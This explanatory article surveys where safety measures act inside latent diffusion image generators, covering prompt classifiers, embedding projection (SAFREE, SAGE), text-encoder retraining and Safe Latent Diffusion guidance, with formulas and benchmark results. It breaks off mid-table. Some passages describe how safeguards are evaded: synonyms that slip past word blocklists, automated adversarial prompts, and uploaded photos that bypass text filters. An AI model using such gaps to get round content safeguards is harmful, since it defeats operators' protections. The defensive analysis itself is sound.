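# Where safety measures can act inside latent diffusion image generators

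## How a latent diffusion model turns a prompt into a picture

A latent diffusion model is an image generator that works on a compressed version of a picture. It starts from random noise, removes the noise in a series of steps guided by a written prompt, and then expands the result into pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design, which became the basis of Stable Diffusion in 2022. Current open-weight generators such as FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, whose parameters anyone can download, keep the same outline but have replaced nearly every component.

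These generators can also produce pictures that their operators do not want, such as sexual images, gore or copyrighted characters. Operators and researchers respond with safety measures such as prompt filters, corrections during generation and changes to the model's parameters. The generator is a chain of separate networks, and each measure reads or changes something at a specific place in that chain, called its intervention point. That place limits what the measure can detect and alter.

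### One prompt from start to finish

The text encoder, a language network, splits a prompt such as "a lighthouse in a storm, oil painting" into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers for each. The later networks receive the prompt only as these vectors, which together are called the prompt embedding.

A random number generator then fills a small grid, called the starting latent, with noise. The grid contains no information about the lighthouse, and a different random seed will give a different picture for the same prompt.

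The denoiser does most of the computation. At each step it receives the current latent, the noise level and the prompt embedding, and it predicts how the latent should change. A sampler, the routine that manages the steps, applies part of that change and runs the denoiser again. Early steps fix the layout, such as where the tower and the sea go, and later steps refine it. After the last step, the decoder converts the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

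The number of steps varies widely. Rombach and colleagues cite 25 to 1,000 for the diffusion models of their day, and Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, give 50 to 250 denoiser evaluations as typical for newer models. Distillation, which trains a faster copy to match a slower original, reduces the number of steps. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, went from 40 steps to 4 with visually comparable results, which leaves a tenth as many opportunities for a safety measure that acts between steps.

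The encoder, which compresses a picture into a latent, does not run during plain text-to-image generation. Developers use it in training to produce the latents from which the denoiser learns, and users need it to edit their own pictures. In FLUX.1 Kontext, a model for both generation and editing, the encoder turns the user's picture into latent tokens, which the model appends to the tokens of the picture it is generating. If the user provides no picture, the model omits those tokens. According to *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026), Qwen-Image-Edit sends the user's picture through both a vision-language model, which captures what the picture shows, and the encoder, which captures its exact appearance. Anything that happens at the encoder, including an attack on it, therefore affects editing but not plain generation.

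### Why the model compresses pictures first

A 512 × 512 colour picture has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Stable Diffusion's encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers, or channels, for each cell of the resulting grid. That makes 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values, 48 times fewer. This saves the most computation in the denoiser, which runs many times per picture, while the decoder runs once. According to Rombach and colleagues, training the strongest diffusion models that worked directly on pixels took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days, and producing 50,000 sample pictures took about five days on one processor.

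Rombach and colleagues also argued that a denoiser trained on pixels wastes capacity, because it has to process all of a digital picture's bits, most of which encode detail that no viewer notices. They split learning into two parts. An autoencoder, which is an encoder and a decoder trained as a pair to reproduce their input, handles perceptual compression, removing high-frequency detail while losing little of the meaning. The denoiser handles semantic compression, which captures what pictures contain and how the contents fit together.

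In the example, the denoiser determines that there is a tower, that waves break against it and that the whole looks like a painting. The decoder adds the grain and crisp edges. Each latent cell holds four numbers for a block of 8 × 8 pixels, which has 192 values, so the decoder has to fill in a lot of detail, but only local detail. Whether a picture shows a naked person is, for practical purposes, already fixed in the finished latent.

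Rombach and colleagues tested how far to compress images by comparing models with shrinking factors from 1 (no compression) to 32, using equal computing resources. Factors of 1 and 2 made training slow, a factor of 32 lost too much information, and factors from 4 to 16 worked well. After two million training steps, the model with factor 8 was 38 points better than the uncompressed, pixel-based model on FID, a measure of image quality defined below.

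Later autoencoders keep more information about the picture. FLUX.1 uses 16 channels, where the original Stable Diffusion used 4. Batifol and colleagues had several autoencoders reproduce 4,096 photographs and measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic score for pixel accuracy. FLUX.1 scored 31.1 decibels and the original Stable Diffusion 25.0, so FLUX.1 had roughly a quarter of the squared error. Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks each side by 16 and keeps 64 channels. For a 512 × 512 picture, that gives 32 × 32 × 64 = 65,536 values, the same number as FLUX.1's 64 × 64 × 16 and a twelfth of the number of pixel values.

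Qwen-Image-2.0 also departs from the original division of labour. Its developers trained the autoencoder with an additional objective that aligns latents with semantic features of the pictures, because a denoiser learns such latents more easily. Safety measures that read latents face a practical difficulty because the latent grids of different generators differ in shape, statistics and what their channels encode.

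### The arithmetic of denoising

To train a denoiser, developers add noise to clean latents and have the network predict it. Let z₀ be a clean latent and ε a grid of Gaussian noise of the same size. The noisy latent at noise level t, in the notation of Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, is

zₜ = √ᾱₜ × z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε

where ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. The denoiser receives zₜ, t and the prompt embedding c, and training minimises the squared difference between its prediction ε̂ and the true ε. Solving the equation for z₀ gives an estimate of the finished latent from any single step:

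ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

This is the clean-latent estimate for models that predict noise. Many newer generators use flow matching instead, which connects noise and picture by a straight line. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, write it with t = 0 for pure noise x₀ and t = 1 for the clean latent x₁:

xₜ = t × x₁ + (1 − t) × x₀

The denoiser predicts the velocity v = x₁ − x₀, the direction and distance from noise to picture. The sampler moves a short way along it, from time t to a later time t′, by computing xₜ + (t′ − t) × v. Going the whole remaining distance at once gives the clean-latent estimate:

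x₁ = xₜ + (1 − t) × v

Some papers number time in the opposite direction, so their formulas cannot be combined directly with the ones here. One example is *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), which describes the architecture of Stable Diffusion 3.

Suppose a single latent value has a noise value of −0.6 and a clean value of 1.0, so that v = 1.6. At t = 0.4 the current value is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × (−0.6) = 0.04, which is close to neither the noise value nor the clean value. The estimate of the clean value is 0.04 + 0.6 × 1.6 = 1.0, which is correct. An ordinary sampling step to t = 0.5 would move the current value only to 0.04 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.20.

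That result assumes a perfect prediction of v. A real denoiser, trained on many pictures, tends to predict an average over those that would fit the noisy latent. If it predicts 1.3 instead of 1.6, the estimate at t = 0.4 is 0.82. The same error at t = 0.9 shifts the estimate by only 0.03. Estimates therefore improve during generation, but they can be informative early. Wang and colleagues show an example from Z-Image-Turbo, a nine-step model, in which the decoded estimate contains a recognisable scene by the third or fourth step, when the latent still looks like noise. Because the denoiser has already computed v, the estimate takes only one multiplication and one addition per value.

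Classifier-free guidance sets how strongly the prompt counts. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, taught one denoiser to predict with and without a condition by dropping the condition at random during training; Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a dropout rate of 10%. At each sampling step the denoiser then runs twice, and the sampler extrapolates from one prediction through the other:

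guided prediction = ε̂(zₜ) + s × [ε̂(zₜ, c) − ε̂(zₜ)]

With a guidance scale of s = 1, the result is the prediction with the prompt. If the denoiser predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, far above both predictions. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) × ε̂(zₜ, c) − w × ε̂(zₜ), where s = 1 + w. Stronger guidance produces pictures that fit the condition better and vary less. Flow-matching models can apply the rule to v instead of ε̂. Safety guidance adds a term to the rule that points away from an unwanted concept. Some generators don't expose both predictions. FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], for example, has guidance distilled into the network, which outputs the guided prediction directly.

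### How the prompt reaches the denoiser

The denoiser of Rombach and colleagues is a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that shrinks its working grid and then enlarges it again. It reads the prompt through cross-attention layers, which compute

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

The network computes a query Q from each position in the latent, and a key K and a value V from each token of the prompt embedding; d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns the matches between queries and keys into weights that add up to 1, and each position receives a weighted average of the values. A position in the middle of the tower might give most of its weight to "lighthouse". Two learned matrices in each such layer produce the keys and values, so the prompt enters the U-Net at known layers through known matrices. The prompt embedding stays the same throughout.

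Esser and colleagues considered such a fixed text representation "not ideal." Their diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches of 2 × 2 cells, turns each patch into a token, and joins these to the text tokens in one sequence. A 64 × 64 latent yields 1,024 image tokens. The model uses separate weights for text and image tokens, but attention runs over the whole sequence, so information flows both ways and the text representation changes from block to block. A condensed summary of the prompt, together with the noise level, also controls how each block rescales its activations.

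FLUX.1 extends this design by adding single-stream blocks, which apply one set of weights to all tokens. Its double-stream blocks follow the scheme just described, with separate weights for text and image. *ReFlex* (2025) counts 19 double-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks. At the end, the model discards the text tokens and decodes the image tokens. FLUX.2 stacks its blocks in the same order. Removing a concept from this design is harder than removing it from a U-Net, because the prompt does not have to pass through a small set of matrices, and after a few blocks the image tokens may carry the concept as well.

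Text encoders have changed just as much. The first Stable Diffusion models used the text half of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Of the five current generators that Wang and colleagues tested, Z-Image-Turbo and FLUX.2-klein-base-9B use large language models (Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B). The other three, Qwen-Image-2512, HunyuanImage-2.1 and InternVL-U, use vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Qwen-Image uses a vision-language model because such a model has already aligned its representations of language and images, and because it can take in pictures, which makes editing possible.

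The prompt embedding can contain more than the prompt. According to *Analysis-by-Proxy* (2026), Qwen-Image-Edit passes the user's picture and instruction together through the 28 layers of a vision-language model, and the denoiser receives the last layer's output. The embedding can also reflect words the user never wrote. In Qwen-Image-2.0, a separate language model called a prompt enhancer expands short requests into detailed descriptions before the text encoder runs. A filter on the user's words and a classifier on the prompt embedding may therefore be checking different text.

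### How researchers measure safety and its side effects

The basic measure is the unsafe-output rate, the share of generated pictures that a specified classifier or judge marks as unsafe. It depends on both the prompts and the judge.

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues compiled the best-known prompt set, I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), for *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023). They searched an online gallery with 26 keywords and kept 4,703 distinct prompts that real users had given to Stable Diffusion, in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, yet Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate pictures from them 39% of the time.

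Schramowski and colleagues got that 39% by counting a picture as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. Q16, tuned on data about people's moral judgements of images, flags a wide range of inappropriate content. NudeNet detects nudity, but the researchers counted only exposed genitalia. Q16 is strict and also flags some harmless pictures. The researchers put the false-positive rate at about 9%, the overall share still flagged under the strongest setting of their own safety measure. A score of 9% may therefore mean that almost nothing objectionable is left.

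I2P is also dated. Wang and colleagues ran its sexual prompts through five current generators, using a vision-language model as judge, and got pornographic pictures for 3% to 16% of prompts. Their own prompts, derived from real photographs, had rates of 31% to 77%. They have an interest in their own benchmark, but the gap is wide enough to show that a low rate on I2P does not necessarily mean a model is safe. Other prompt sets have high rates because of how their prompts were selected. Six-CD, for example, keeps a prompt only if it produced unsafe pictures in at least four of five attempts.

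Safety measures can also damage harmless pictures, and two older metrics are supposed to reveal this. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network computes features for every picture, and the metric compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, as the similarity between CLIP's vector for the picture and its vector for the text. A higher score means a closer match, though some papers report a distance instead, where lower is better.

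Neither metric is a reliable guide to what users notice. At the strongest setting of Schramowski and colleagues' safety measure, FID worsened from 14.4 to 18.8, while the CLIP distance barely moved, from 0.75 to 0.76. Yet people who compared the pictures rated the altered version as equal or better in quality about 64% of the time. Both metrics are also averages over thousands of pictures, so they can barely change even when a safety measure ruins a small share of legitimate requests.

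Benign disturbance is the share of harmless requests that a safety measure blocks or visibly alters. Wang and colleagues calculate it only over cases where both the prompt and the picture generated without the safety measure are safe, and they use a vision-language model to judge whether the measure changed the picture's meaning. This leaves out mistakes on borderline requests, where the prompt sounds risky but the picture is harmless. When they measure safety, they count every blocked request as safe. Neither number means much without the other, because a filter that refused everything would score 100% on safety but also 100% on benign disturbance, the worst possible score.

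### The intervention points

The table follows the order of the chain, except that changes to the denoiser's weights take effect before any request arrives.

| Intervention point | Information that exists there | What a safety measure can change there |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's words; the rewritten prompt, if the system has a prompt enhancer | Refuse the request or rewrite the text |
| Text encoder and prompt embedding | One vector per token; in some editing systems, also content from the user's picture | The vectors, or the text encoder's weights |
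| User's picture and encoder (editing only) | The pixels of the picture and the latent made from them | Refuse the picture; alter its pixels or its latent; the encoder's weights |
| Denoiser's weights | The trained parameters, without any particular request | The parameters, by further training or by direct editing |
| Denoiser's activations | Attention patterns and internal features at each layer and step; in a diffusion transformer, text and image tokens together | Strengthen, weaken or replace features during generation |
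| Denoiser's prediction | The predicted noise or velocity at each step, with the prompt and, in many models, without it | The guidance scale; additional guidance terms |
| Unfinished latent | The noisy latent and the clean-latent estimate | Stop the generation or alter the latent |
| Decoder | The finished latent | Withhold decoding; the decoder's weights |
| Finished picture | All the pixels | Withhold, blur or label the picture |

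## The case for acting on the text conditioning

The text encoder turns every written request into a prompt embedding before denoising starts. A safety measure that acts here only has to check or change one array of numbers, rather than monitor an image over dozens of steps, and a refused request requires no denoising. The embedding can also expose the gibberish-looking prompts that attackers find by automated search. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the text encoder maps even unreadable strings into the same space as ordinary sentences. *SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) argues that changing the denoiser's weights tends to degrade harmless images too, because the denoiser generates the image, whereas changing the text encoder leaves that ability intact.

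### Classifying the embedding

The simplest measure uses the text embedding to decide whether to refuse. Some commercial services block prompts that contain words from a forbidden list, but a user can get around this with a synonym that isn't listed. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar et al., 2024) keeps the list but checks prompts against it by meaning instead of spelling.

Latent Guard adds a small trained layer on top of the frozen text encoder. For each concept on a blocklist, the layer runs cross-attention, with the concept supplying the query and the prompt's tokens supplying the keys and values. Given the concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered", most of the weight should go to the last word. The layer then outputs one vector for the concept and one for the prompt in relation to that concept. If the cosine distance between them falls below a threshold for any concept, the system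 blocks the prompt.

For training, a language model wrote prompts around 578 harmful concepts, then rewrote each prompt into a harmless near-copy, such as "a man gets kissed". Training pulls a concept's vector towards the unsafe prompt and away from the harmless copy. Without the harmless prompts, the layer became much worse at recognising synonyms. Its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.914 to 0.607, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

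On prompts that contained a listed concept, Latent Guard classified 86.8% correctly, against 80.5% for a plain word list. The gap was much wider for synonyms (82.8% against 54.9%) and for adversarial strings (82.9% against 58.7%). The adversarial strings are a favourable test because Liu and colleagues optimised them to match the original prompt's embedding in the text encoder, which an embedding check can detect. They did not optimise the strings against Latent Guard's own layer. Checking a prompt against all 578 concepts took about a millisecond.

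An operator can add a concept to the system's list without retraining. With a list of 145 concepts absent from training, accuracy on explicit prompts was 86.7%. But the system only finds concepts on its list. On an outside collection of prompts, accuracy fell from 79.4% with the full list to 60.0% with half of it and 54.8% with a tenth, which is little better than guessing.

The prompt classifier in *InGuard*, which a team at Alibaba published in September 2026, needs no list. It averages the token vectors and passes the result to a small network with three outputs: a level from 0 to 5 for sexual content, another for gore, and a label for copyrighted characters, five of which the operator wants to control. The generator's text encoder is a language model with billions of parameters, so the classifier can use the encoder's representation of language and add only 5.8 to 15.8 million parameters.

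Wang and colleagues compared the internal classifier with two external classifiers built on separate, smaller language models. The better external classifier judged the level of sexual content correctly for 90.7% of prompts. The internal classifier did so for 93.0% to 93.8%, depending on the generator, which is between a quarter and a third fewer errors. False alarms on harmless prompts fell from 8.0% to between 3.8% and 6.6%. The training and test prompts came from the same process, although from different source pictures, so the margin could differ on real traffic.

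Even a more accurate prompt classifier flags many requests that would produce safe pictures. The internal classifier flagged 35% to 47% of the requests whose pictures were safe when generated without a guard, almost the same share as the better external classifier. Most of these prompts asked for something risky but produced a harmless picture. The share would be much lower in ordinary use, because the benchmark consists largely of risky prompts, but a system that refused every flagged prompt would still deny many users harmless pictures. InGuard therefore refuses only the highest level of sexual content outright (the threshold for gore varies by generator). It sends the remaining flagged prompts to SAGE, which edits the embedding and lets the generation go ahead.

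### Projecting risky tokens away from unsafe concepts

SAGE builds on SAFREE, which requires no training. The operator describes the unwanted concept in a few phrases, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography". The text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and these vectors become the columns of a matrix C. For any token vector p,

p′ = (I − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ) × p

is the part of p that has nothing in common with the concept vectors; I is the identity matrix. The factor (CᵀC)⁻¹ corrects for the length of the concept vectors and for their overlap, so that the calculation subtracts a component shared by two concepts only once.

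In two dimensions, take a single concept vector (3, 4) and a token vector p = (2, 1). Then CᵀC = 3² + 4² = 25, and CCᵀ has the rows (9, 12) and (12, 16). Dividing by 25 and subtracting from the identity gives a matrix with the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Multiplied by p, it yields

p′ = (0.64 × 2 − 0.48 × 1, −0.48 × 2 + 0.36 × 1) = (0.80, −0.60)

The calculation removes (1.2, 1.6), which is 0.4 times the concept vector. The remainder is at right angles to the concept, since 3 × 0.80 + 4 × (−0.60) = 0. This example has only two dimensions, so removing one would leave every token on a single line, with most of its meaning lost. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so removing a dozen leaves nearly all of them. The method assumes that those few directions contain the harmful meaning and little else, which is disputed.

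Projecting every token would alter the harmless ones too, so SAFREE first identifies trigger tokens. It leaves out one token at a time, averages the others, and measures the length of the average's component outside the concept space. If removing a token increases this length, the token was moving the prompt towards the concept. SAFREE treats a token as a trigger if the length measured without it is more than 1% above the mean of the lengths for the other tokens. Suppose removing each of a prompt's four tokens in turn gives lengths of 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 and 1.03. For the last token, the mean of the other three lengths is 0.99 and the ratio is 1.03 / 0.99 = 1.04, so SAFREE replaces it. The third token has a ratio of 1.00 and is left unchanged.

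After removing the concept, SAFREE projects the token onto the space spanned by the prompt's leave-one-out averages, to keep it close to the input the denoiser normally receives for such a prompt. During denoising, it uses the edited embedding for only some of the steps (between 5 and 9, by its formula) and the original for the rest. It also weakens certain low-frequency features in the denoiser.

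Most of SAFREE's protection came from its token projection, which acts on the text conditioning. Yoon and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts from P4D and MMA-Diffusion, two automated attacks designed to elicit nudity. P4D prompts succeeded 98.7% of the time without a defence, 41.7% with the token projection alone and 38.4% with the complete method. The defence was weaker against MMA-Diffusion, where the corresponding rates were 95.7%, 59.7% and 58.5%. On the ordinary user prompts of I2P, the rate fell from 17.8% to 3.4%. SAFREE also slows generation. A picture took 9.85 seconds, compared with 6.78 for a generator with edited weights, which does no additional work per picture.

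#### A soft gate instead of a threshold

SAFREE's threshold can treat nearly identical tokens in opposite ways. A token with a ratio of 1.009 keeps its original vector, while one with 1.011 gets the full replacement. SAGE, whose name stands for Soft-gated Asymmetric Guardrail for Embeddings, mixes the two vectors instead:

new vector = (1 − γ) × p + γ × p̂, where γ = σ((r − (1 + α)) / τ)

Here p̂ is the fully projected token, r is its ratio, α sets the threshold (0.01 in SAFREE) and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The temperature τ determines how gradual the change is, and the gate is called "asymmetric" because τ can differ above and below the threshold. With α = 0.01 and an illustrative τ of 0.01, ratios of 1.009 and 1.011 give γ = 0.48 and 0.52, so the two tokens are treated almost the same. A ratio of 1.04 gives 0.95. But an average token, with a ratio of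 1.00, gives 0.27, so SAGE moves it about a quarter of the way to p̂, whereas SAFREE would leave it unchanged. *InGuard* acknowledges that the gate does not by itself guarantee less disturbance of harmless content.

SAGE also differs from SAFREE in other ways. It uses the classifier's labels to choose which concepts to remove: 13 sexual concepts, 11 gore concepts, or the names of the detected character, all in both English and Chinese. It edits only the user's words, not the template text and padding that surround them in modern text encoders. It projects onto the prompt's own space first and removes the concept last, whereas SAFREE's final projection can put some of the concept back. It also re-encodes the whole prompt once for each token, leaving that token out, so a 50-token prompt requires 50 additional encodings by a model with billions of parameters. This weakens the argument that acting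 on the text adds almost no computation.

Wang and colleagues ran both methods on the same flagged prompts with five generators. The table shows success (the share of originally unsafe pictures that became safe) and benign disturbance.

| Generator | Success, SAFREE | Success, SAGE | Benign disturbance, SAFREE | Benign disturbance, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 49.2% | 67.0% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
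| Qwen-Image-2512 | 46.7% | 55.9% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 21.4% | 29.9% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 58.2% | 67.6% | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| InternVL-U | 29.2% | 54.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% |

SAGE did better on both measures in every case. How much of this improvement comes from the soft gate is unclear, because the researchers tested SAGE only as a complete package and tuned α separately for each generator and category. Even with SAGE, between a third and 70% of the unsafe pictures stayed unsafe, which is why InGuard has a detector that checks the unfinished latent later.

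"Success" means only that a vision-language model classified the first picture as unsafe and the second as safe. The model did not assess whether the second picture still showed what the user had requested. In some published examples, people gain clothing while the scene around them stays recognisable, but an unrelated landscape would also have counted as a success. The benign disturbance figures do not fill this gap, because they exclude every request with a risky prompt. When such a prompt had produced a harmless picture anyway, as in most of the classifier's 35% to 47%, nobody measured SAGE's effect on the picture.

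### Retraining the text encoder

Instead of correcting embeddings one request at a time, developers can train the text encoder to produce different ones. SafeText does this with 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from an image-sharing site. The training minimises

L_u − λ × L_e

where L_u is the average distance between the new and the old embeddings of safe prompts, and L_e measures how far the embeddings of unsafe prompts have turned away from the old ones. The weight λ, set to 0.2, balances the two. L_e reaches its maximum when the new embedding is at right angles to the old one.

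Hu and colleagues chose to measure direction because of an experiment on the embeddings of unsafe prompts. Rotating the embeddings removed 99.3% of the exposed body parts that a nudity detector found in the pictures, while stretching them by the same amount removed only 35.7%.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeText removed at least 98.7% of exposed body parts across four sets of ordinary unsafe prompts, and at least 98.4% under three attacks, including SneakyPrompt, which adapts its prompts to the defended model. It changed harmless pictures less than six earlier methods did, scoring 0.21 to 0.22 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical, while the others scored 0.50 or more. This is good evidence for the argument about side effects, but only for sexual content. The objective also pushes the embeddings of unsafe prompts away from their original positions without specifying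 where they should end up, and counting exposed body parts doesn't measure whether the resulting picture is related to the request.

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, do specify where an unsafe caption's embedding should move. They started with real photographs and harmless captions, had a language model rewrite each caption around a harmful concept, and generated a picture from the rewritten caption. Training moves the embedding of each unsafe caption towards the one that the original CLIP gives to the harmless caption it came from. Safe captions keep their original embeddings, including any rewritten captions that turned out to be safe.

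With the retrained text encoder, the unsafe-output rate on I2P fell from 38.1% to 3.5% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 33.6% to 4.6% for its larger successor SDXL. NudeNet and Q16, the detectors that produced these figures, had also labelled the training pictures, so Poppi and colleagues repeated the test with an unrelated judge. In that test, the rate fell from 24.8% to 1.8% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 33.4% to 1.8% for SDXL. Twenty annotators also compared ShieldCLIP's pictures with those of three rival methods. In each pairing, ShieldCLIP received about three quarters or more of the preferences for keeping to the prompt. It therefore did better than the rivals, but the comparison did not measure how close it comes to the original generator.

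Shifting the training weights from preserving safe content towards redirecting unsafe content cut the unsafe-output rate on the researchers' own test prompts from 3.3% to 0.7%, but worsened FID on harmless captions from 15.1 to 19.6. They chose an intermediate version, with an unsafe-output rate of 1.0% and an FID of 17.8. Both retraining papers used CLIP text encoders, and neither tested the method on the large language models that have replaced CLIP in current generators.

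### What the text does not reveal

All of these methods assume that a dangerous picture starts from a dangerous embedding. *DTVI* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2026) gives a counterexample. The prompt "a woman, renaissance style, art" contains no objectionable word but may well produce a nude, because the generator learned to link that style with nudity from its training images. A classifier could learn to flag such prompts, but it would then also flag those from people who want a clothed Renaissance portrait.

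The ShieldCLIP data roughly show how often a caption and its picture differ in safety. Poppi and colleagues labelled the caption and picture in each generated pair separately. In 8.4% of pairs, a safe caption had led to an unsafe picture, such as when a caption about an operating room produced disturbing surgical images. In 30.5%, an unsafe caption had led to a safe picture. They used generators without the usual restraints on explicit content, which probably raises the 8.4% figure. Some of the mismatches are labelling errors, since human reviewers agreed with the automatic labels for only 86% of the captions and 81% of the pictures.

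Editing single tokens can also leave unwanted meaning behind, because the text encoder's self-attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector. In "a naked woman", the vector for "woman" already carries some of the meaning of "naked", so replacing only the vector for "naked" does not fully remove that meaning. Adversarial prompts exploit this by spreading their meaning over the whole sequence, so that no single token stands out.

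Tan and colleagues respond by editing every token. They train a linear classifier to find one direction for each of seven categories of harm, such as violence, self-harm and sexual content, and subtract each token's component along those directions. With one category at full strength, this is the projection described above, applied to the whole prompt. They then shift the embedding away from the average unsafe prompt and limit the total change to 10% of the embedding's size.

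They do not expect this to be enough, because whatever survives in the embedding enters the denoiser again at every step. DTVI therefore also weakens features in the denoiser's cross-attention layers that resemble the average difference between unsafe and safe prompts. The table shows how each half performed alone on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The percentages are reductions in the number of unsafe pictures, and the last column is the change in harmless pictures, measured by LPIPS.

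| Intervention | I2P, sexual prompts | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | Average | Change in harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 80.0% | 55.6% | 27.0% | 54.2% | 0.40 |
| Denoiser only | 74.0% | 90.0% | 68.8% | 77.6% | 0.26 |
| Both | 94.7% | 97.5% | 86.7% | 93.0% | 0.43 |

The text edit did slightly better than the denoiser edit on ordinary users' prompts but much worse on the two attacks. It also altered harmless pictures more, partly because DTVI is designed to edit every request, without a classifier to let harmless prompts through unchanged.

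Acting on the text can stop attacks. SafeText removed 99.2% of exposed body parts on MMA-Diffusion prompts, and ShieldCLIP left 1.3% of pictures from such prompts unsafe, both without changing the denoiser. The studies use different judges and samples, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the difference between these results and the weak result of DTVI's text half is too large to ignore. DTVI's text half is a small linear correction with a cap on its size. Loosening the cap in the full system raised its protection from 68.4% to 92.9%, while FID worsened from 15.4 to 27.7. The weak result reflects the limits of that kind of correction more than the limits of the prompt embedding as a place to intervene.

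Improving the text side cannot deal with content that arrives by another route. For example, a user might upload an explicit photograph and ask the generator to "change the background to a beach". The instruction and its embedding are both harmless. In FLUX.1 Kontext, the photograph bypasses the text encoder, so neither a classifier on the prompt embedding nor a retrained text encoder receives it. *InGuard* tested only written prompts. Qwen-Image-Edit is a partial exception because its prompt embedding also reflects the photograph. A classifier there might detect the explicit photograph, allowing the operator to refuse the request. Editing the embedding would be less reliable, because the photograph also reaches the denoiser through the image encoder.

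## The case for steering the denoiser while it runs

Everything in the picture passes through the denoiser, whether it came from the prompt, an uploaded photograph or an association in the training data. A safety measure that acts during denoising can therefore respond to the image as it forms, including content that the prompt does not mention. It also leaves the weights unchanged, so an operator can adjust its strength for each request or switch it off.

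Schramowski and colleagues demonstrated the advantage with ambiguous prompts. They gave Stable Diffusion the name of a country followed by "body", as in "japanese body", and generated 100 pictures for each of 50 countries. On average 35% of the pictures showed explicit nudity, and for Japan over 75% did, although none of the prompts mentioned nudity. Their steering method, Safe Latent Diffusion, reduced the average to about 9% and the rate for Japan to about 12%. Neither they nor the developers of the later methods described below tested steering on uploaded pictures.

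### From classifier-free guidance to Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion extends classifier-free guidance with a third prediction, conditioned on a text c_S that describes unwanted content. The default text is a list of 20 terms, such as "violence", "nudity" and "weapons". The sampler then uses

guided prediction = ε̂(zₜ) + s × [ε̂(zₜ, c) − ε̂(zₜ) − γ]

γ = μ × [ε̂(zₜ, c_S) − ε̂(zₜ)]

The safety term γ points from the prediction without a prompt towards the unwanted concept, and the minus sign turns it into a push away. The factor μ determines how hard to push. The method calculates it separately for every number in the latent:

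μ = min(1, s_S × |ε̂(zₜ, c) − ε̂(zₜ, c_S)|) if ε̂(zₜ, c) − ε̂(zₜ, c_S) < λ, and 0 otherwise

Here s_S is the safety scale and λ is the threshold. (The published formula has "max" in place of "min", but the accompanying text describes a cap at 1.) The threshold is meant to pick out the places where the prompt moves the image towards the concept.

In the earlier guidance example, predictions of 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it gave 0.95 at a scale of 7.5. Suppose safety guidance is added with λ = 0.01 and s_S = 1,000. If the prediction for the unwanted concept is 0.32, the difference is 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02, which is below the threshold λ. Multiplying its size by s_S gives 20, which is capped at 1, so γ = 1 × (0.32 − 0.20) = 0.12. The guided prediction becomes 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.05. If the prediction for the concept is 0.22 instead, the difference is 0.08, which is above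 the threshold, so safety guidance has no effect and the guided prediction stays at 0.95.

The threshold is a rough test because the comparison depends on the sign of the predictions. Reversing the signs in the first case gives predictions of −0.20, −0.30 and −0.32. The difference is then +0.02, and the method does not change the value.

Two further parameters limit how much of the picture changes. During a warm-up period at the start, the sampler ignores the safety term, so that the overall composition can form as it would have without it. Momentum strengthens the push on values that the method keeps correcting in the same direction:

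γₜ = μ × [ε̂(zₜ, c_S) − ε̂(zₜ)] + s_m × νₜ

νₜ₊₁ = β × νₜ + (1 − β) × γₜ

The running average ν starts at zero and builds up even during the warm-up. With s_m = 0.3 and β = 0.4, a safety term that would otherwise be 0.12 at every step gradually rises to 0.17. Content that formed early therefore gets a stronger correction once the warm-up ends.

Schramowski and colleagues proposed four settings. The table shows how each performed on I2P with Stable Diffusion 1.4, next to a negative prompt that used the same list of terms.

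| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale s_S | Threshold λ | Momentum scale s_m | Unsafe-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | – | – | – | – | 39% |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | – | 18% |
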